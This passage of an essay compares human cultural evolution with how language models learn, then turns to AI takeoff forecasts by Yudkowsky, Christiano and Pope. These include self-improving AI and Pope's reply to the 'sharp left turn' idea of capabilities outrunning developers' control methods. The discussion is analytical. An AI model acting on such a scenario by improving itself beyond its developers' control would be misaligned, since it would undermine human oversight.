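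This is good evidence that transmission can be enough if the learner can use what it receives. Chimpanzees show why that condition matters. In Herrmann and colleagues' experiment, they rarely copied a demonstrated solution, so a richer culture to copy would have helped them little. Engineers built the capable learner for language models after decades of trying different designs, but natural selection had to produce the human one. Berwick and Chomsky, Pinker, and Tomasello mainly disagree about how it did so.

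The models' success shows that language and culture together are enough to give a transformer general abilities. It doesn't show that culture mattered more than language in human evolution, because the models learned cultural knowledge through words.

### A record that someone had to create

A language model can learn to prove a theorem and to make soup in the same pass through its training data. The people who first found the proof may have spent years on it, and others had to check it, teach it and copy it out before it could appear in a training set. Over a long time, people also tended to keep the methods that worked in the written record. Early humans had no such record. A model's success therefore shows how useful accumulated knowledge is to someone who inherits it, but not how people began to accumulate it.

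To study that, researchers would need a population of networks that starts without any human text. Each new network would learn from the previous generation for a limited time, try to improve on what it learned, and pass on the result. Nisioti and colleagues' groups of models managed, with difficulty, to build on one another's discoveries in a game, but those models had already learned from human writing.

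Another important difference is writing, which is about 5,000 years old. If language is between 60,000 and 200,000 years old, as Berwick and Chomsky's dates for Merge suggest, people have had writing for about 2.5 to 8 per cent of that time. Before writing, a group could keep only the knowledge that its living members remembered or could recover from the things they made, which is why the Polar Inuit could lose their kayaks in an epidemic. A model can learn from millions of people who died centuries ago. Much of what it gains may therefore come from writing and printing, which can't explain how humans first settled deserts and Arctic coasts.

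Text also leaves out much of what early speech could rely on. Someone teaching a child to make a spear can hold up the stone and say "like this". A model trained only on text needs words for what an early learner could pick up by watching. This makes it hard to say how much text would correspond to the culture of an early human group.

Finally, a transformer learns very differently from an ape. It is trained by backpropagation, which sends the prediction error back through every layer of the network to adjust the weights. Kodner and colleagues report that neuroscientists consider this method implausible for brains. GPT-3 could also look back at about 2,000 tokens exactly as they appeared, and later models at many more, while people soon forget the exact words they hear. Children often treat irregular words as regular, for example by saying "feeled" for "felt", but English-speaking children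 treat regular words as irregular, such as "wang" for "winged", only about 0.2 per cent of the time. Neural networks have repeatedly failed to reproduce this pattern.

Kodner and colleagues compare drawing conclusions about people from language models to studying birds by looking at aeroplanes. The comparison is fair, but aeroplanes do show that flight doesn't require feathers. Models can likewise show that an ability doesn't require some proposed ingredient, even if they can't show how people come to have that ability.

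Researchers could reduce some of these differences. Kallini and Potts suggest giving models a poorer memory for earlier words to see whether they then distinguish possible from impossible languages more as people presumably do. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar test of whether a special starting state makes a network favour natural languages.

### Forecasts of AI progress

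The dispute over human evolution matters to people who forecast AI progress because humans are the only known species whose abilities grew so quickly. A human brain is only about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, but humans can do vastly more. If better brains explain most of that difference, modest improvements to an AI system might also have enormous effects. The human case is weaker evidence for this if most of the difference comes from accumulated culture.

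A calculation with invented figures shows that the expected gain from a larger brain depends heavily on whether brains or accumulated knowledge explain human productivity. Suppose that humans are 1,000 times as productive as chimpanzees, with brains three times as large, and that productivity is proportional to brain size raised to some power k. If brains explain the whole difference, then 3ᵏ = 1,000 and k is about 6.3, so doubling brain size would multiply productivity by about 78. Now suppose that accumulated knowledge multiplies productivity by 200 and better brains by only 5. Then k is about 1.5, and doubling brain size would multiply productivity by less than three. In reality the two factors can't be separated this neatly, since better brains also help people accumulate knowledge.

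Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, emphasises the role of the brain. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he argues that human evolution shows no sign of sharply diminishing returns to better minds. Natural selection turned an ape's abilities into a human's with a moderately larger brain and a few million years of steady pressure. An AI system that could improve its own design might therefore keep finding large gains, much faster than evolution did.

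Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, accepts in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that humans overtook other apes very quickly but doubts that AI will follow the same course. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for the ability to develop technology or accumulate culture, so small changes could have produced large gains once those abilities began to matter. But AI developers try to make each system as useful as they can, so they should find most of the easy improvements along the way. He therefore expects world output to double over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years would still be very fast, at about 19 per cent growth a year.

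Quintin Pope, who also works on alignment, gives culture the largest role. He wrote *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) in reply to a prediction that an AI system's abilities would suddenly generalise much further than its developers' methods for controlling it. He argues that for most of evolutionary history, nearly everything an animal learned died with it. Once humans could pass on what they learned, knowledge began to accumulate and their abilities rose sharply. AI developers already train new models on the human record, so he thinks AI will not repeat that sudden gain. He allows that progress could become fast in other ways, such as through AI systems that do AI research.

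The evidence from language models supports Pope's point that much of a learner's ability can come from the record. It doesn't show that a better learner would gain little. In Chan and colleagues' experiments, for example, recurrent networks failed to learn what transformers learned from the same data. Children's efficiency is another reason to think that much better learners are possible. Nobody knows how much more a system would get from the existing record if it learned as much from each sentence as a child does and also read trillions of words. Yudkowsky could reasonably say that this is the kind of improvement he has in mind.

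Once a model has learned most of what it can from the written record, further progress depends more on how quickly it can add to that record. This need not be slow, since models have already proved new mathematical results, and a developer can give a discovery to every running copy of a model, whereas people have to learn it one at a time.

However, the pace would vary a lot between fields. Suppose a project consists of ten rounds, each of which takes a month of thinking and a month of experiments. If an AI system does the thinking 100 times as fast, the project takes 10.1 months instead of 20, or about half the time. In pure mathematics, where there are no experiments to wait for, a project could go up to 100 times as fast. A cultural explanation of human success is therefore compatible with very rapid AI progress, particularly in fields where a computer can check the answers.
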